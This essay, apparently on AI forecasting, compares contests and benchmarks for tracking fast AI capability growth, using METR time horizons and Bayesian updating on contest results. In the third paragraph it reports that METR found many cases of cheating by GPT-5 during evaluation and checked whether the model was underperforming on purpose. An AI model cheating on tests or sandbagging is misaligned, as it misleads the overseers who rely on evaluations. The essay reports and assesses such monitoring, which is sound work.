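Static benchmarks cost the least, but they stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. Understanding AI traces this in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores had almost no room left to rise, and companies stopped reporting them. Contests replace their problems every year, which protects them from leaks, but they can still become too easy for AI, as the IMO did.

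METR has the same difficulty. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it acknowledged that even its enlarged set had few tasks that the latest models failed. Longer tasks are expensive. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks of 27 hours takes 1,620 hours of skilled work, which costs $162,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Tasks ten times as long would cost $1.62 million. Noam Brown pointed out that models can be slow too, so testing one that thinks about a problem for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours. Organisers of a two-day contest can't set a task that takes a person a week.

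The main advantage of contests used to be that they sometimes showed the public what unreleased models could do. The 2025 IMO did this about five months before any comparable open model appeared. Outside evaluators can now test unreleased models too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5 before its release, in which METR could review the model's reasoning. Reviewing the reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. A contest organiser who sees only the submitted answers can learn neither of these things.

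Evaluators need the developer's permission, and they may have to wait for the developer's announcement before they publish. An open contest can include companies that have no agreement with any evaluator. RedNote, which few forecasters were watching, got a perfect score at the 2026 IMO.

Government tests have become the most realistic measure of AI hacking ability, since the UK's AISI can build a network for a model to attack and run the model without its safeguards. Contest organizers are unlikely to build anything comparable for a single weekend. Contests still provide a better comparison with humans, because hundreds of people attempt the same puzzles, but this comparison is weaker now that many contestants use AI.

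### Tenfold growth between contests

A yearly contest is too infrequent to follow an ability that grows as fast as METR's time horizons. If an ability doubles every 3.6 months, its growth in a year is

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

An AI agent that could manage one-hour tasks at one contest could manage ten-hour tasks by the next.

| Time between contests | Growth if ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
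|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

The range of difficulty in a contest limits how many useful results it can give. Suppose the easiest puzzle takes a person 15 minutes and the hardest takes four hours, which is 16 times as long, or four doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, an agent's horizon crosses that range in 14.4 months. A yearly contest will usually take place once during that period, with a 20% chance of taking place twice. Results from outside the period are less useful because the agent solves either very little or almost everything.

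To have any chance of getting the three results needed to identify a jump, the organisers would need puzzles that cover two years of growth, a roughly hundredfold range in length from 15 minutes to 25 hours. Agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so the useful range is somewhat wider than this. Ability in mathematics and hacking may also grow at different rates from ability on METR's software tasks. Still, a yearly contest that measured ability reasonably well when it tripled each year measures it poorly when it grows tenfold.

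Monthly contests would mostly solve this problem if they were equally difficult. A cheaper approach is to run each new model on the latest contest's problems as soon as it is released, which gives several results a year on the same scale. MathArena and Vals AI already do this in mathematics and programming, though the problems may have leaked by the time a model is tested.

### How common sudden jumps are

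If AI usually improves smoothly, forecasters can rely on trends and need contests mainly to catch exceptions. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, argues that sudden jumps across many tasks at once are rare, although a model may improve abruptly at a single task. The claim is that general ability should grow gradually if computing power and research effort do. If those inputs grew fast, progress could still be very fast in calendar time.

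Scores on single tasks jump more often because completing a task can require getting every step right. If a task has ten steps and a model's reliability on each rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting them all right rises from 11% to 60%. Olympiad proofs and hacking puzzles work like this, because one bad step usually spoils the answer. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research in which a sudden jump on one measure became a smooth rise on another, and research in which models' average score over many tasks was predictable but their scores on individual tasks were not.

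The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the DeepMind argument, with a large qualification about speed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research was probably behind much of the increase but had no decisive evidence, according to *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026). If METR is right, an important input grew quickly, so a rapid rise in ability is consistent with the argument.

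Faster growth can look like a jump to someone who checks only occasionally. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the old rate of doubling every seven months would have raised a one-hour horizon to about seven hours. The best public models reached 27 hours, nearly four times the old forecast, though ability did not jump in any single month. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two horizons on different tasks.

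AI ability changed more abruptly in some fields in 2026, notably in exploiting software flaws and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. These changes came so close together that the rarity of such changes is little reassurance to people responsible for computer security.

Expert forecasters also repeatedly underestimated progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher says that software forecasts from January 14, 2026 already seemed much too conservative the following month. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November estimate showed no slowdown. Extending the latest trend would have been more accurate than both forecasts.

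### Adding a contest result to other evidence

A forecaster can combine a contest result with other evidence by using Bayes' rule, which shows how much a new fact should change a probability. Suppose a forecaster estimates from benchmark trends that there is a 20% chance that a public AI model will be able to take over a small company's network unaided within a year. The forecaster can then revise that estimate based on whether an AI agent finishes in the top ten of an upcoming hard hacking contest.

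The forecaster needs two more numbers, and in this invented case they are guesses. If the ability is less than a year away, an agent has a 60% chance of finishing in the top ten. If it is further off, the chance is 20%. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 0.43$$

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 imagined cases:

| | Ability arrives within a year | It does not | Chance that it arrives |
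|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| An agent finishes in the top ten | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| No agent does | 8 | 64 | 11% |

A success is three times as likely if the ability is near as if it is not, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the ability is near. The forecaster still thinks the ability probably won't arrive within the year.

A bad result is weaker evidence when some capable agents don't enter. Suppose half the agents that would have finished in the top ten never enter, whether or not the ability is near. The chance of seeing a success then halves, to 30% if the ability is near and 10% if it is not, and a success still raises the estimate to 43%. But if no agent reaches the top ten, the estimate falls only to 16%, compared with 11% when every capable agent competes. Forecasters should therefore give less weight to the lack of a top-ten finish than to a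 success, unless they have a full list of entrants.

Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The 20% estimate was already based partly on the models' scores on hacking benchmarks. If those scores already made a good contest result likely, the chance of a success when the ability is further off might be 40%, not 20%. A top-ten finish would then raise the estimate only to 27%.

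Stating probabilities before a contest helps because nobody can then adjust them to fit the result. In 2022, Christiano wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Those figures imply that he thought gold was twice as likely if such AI was coming by 2040 than if it wasn't. He also wrote that a bronze or silver medal would not change his view, so he didn't need to reinterpret Google's silver-level score in 2024.

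The 2025 olympiad should have changed forecasts much more than the 2026 one. In 2025 the best public model seemed far from a gold medal, and then two companies announced results from much better systems. By July 2026, public models had already scored far higher on harder mathematics than the year before. Perfect scores at that year's olympiad were likely whether or not AI was about to solve famous open problems, so they should have changed a well-informed forecast very little.
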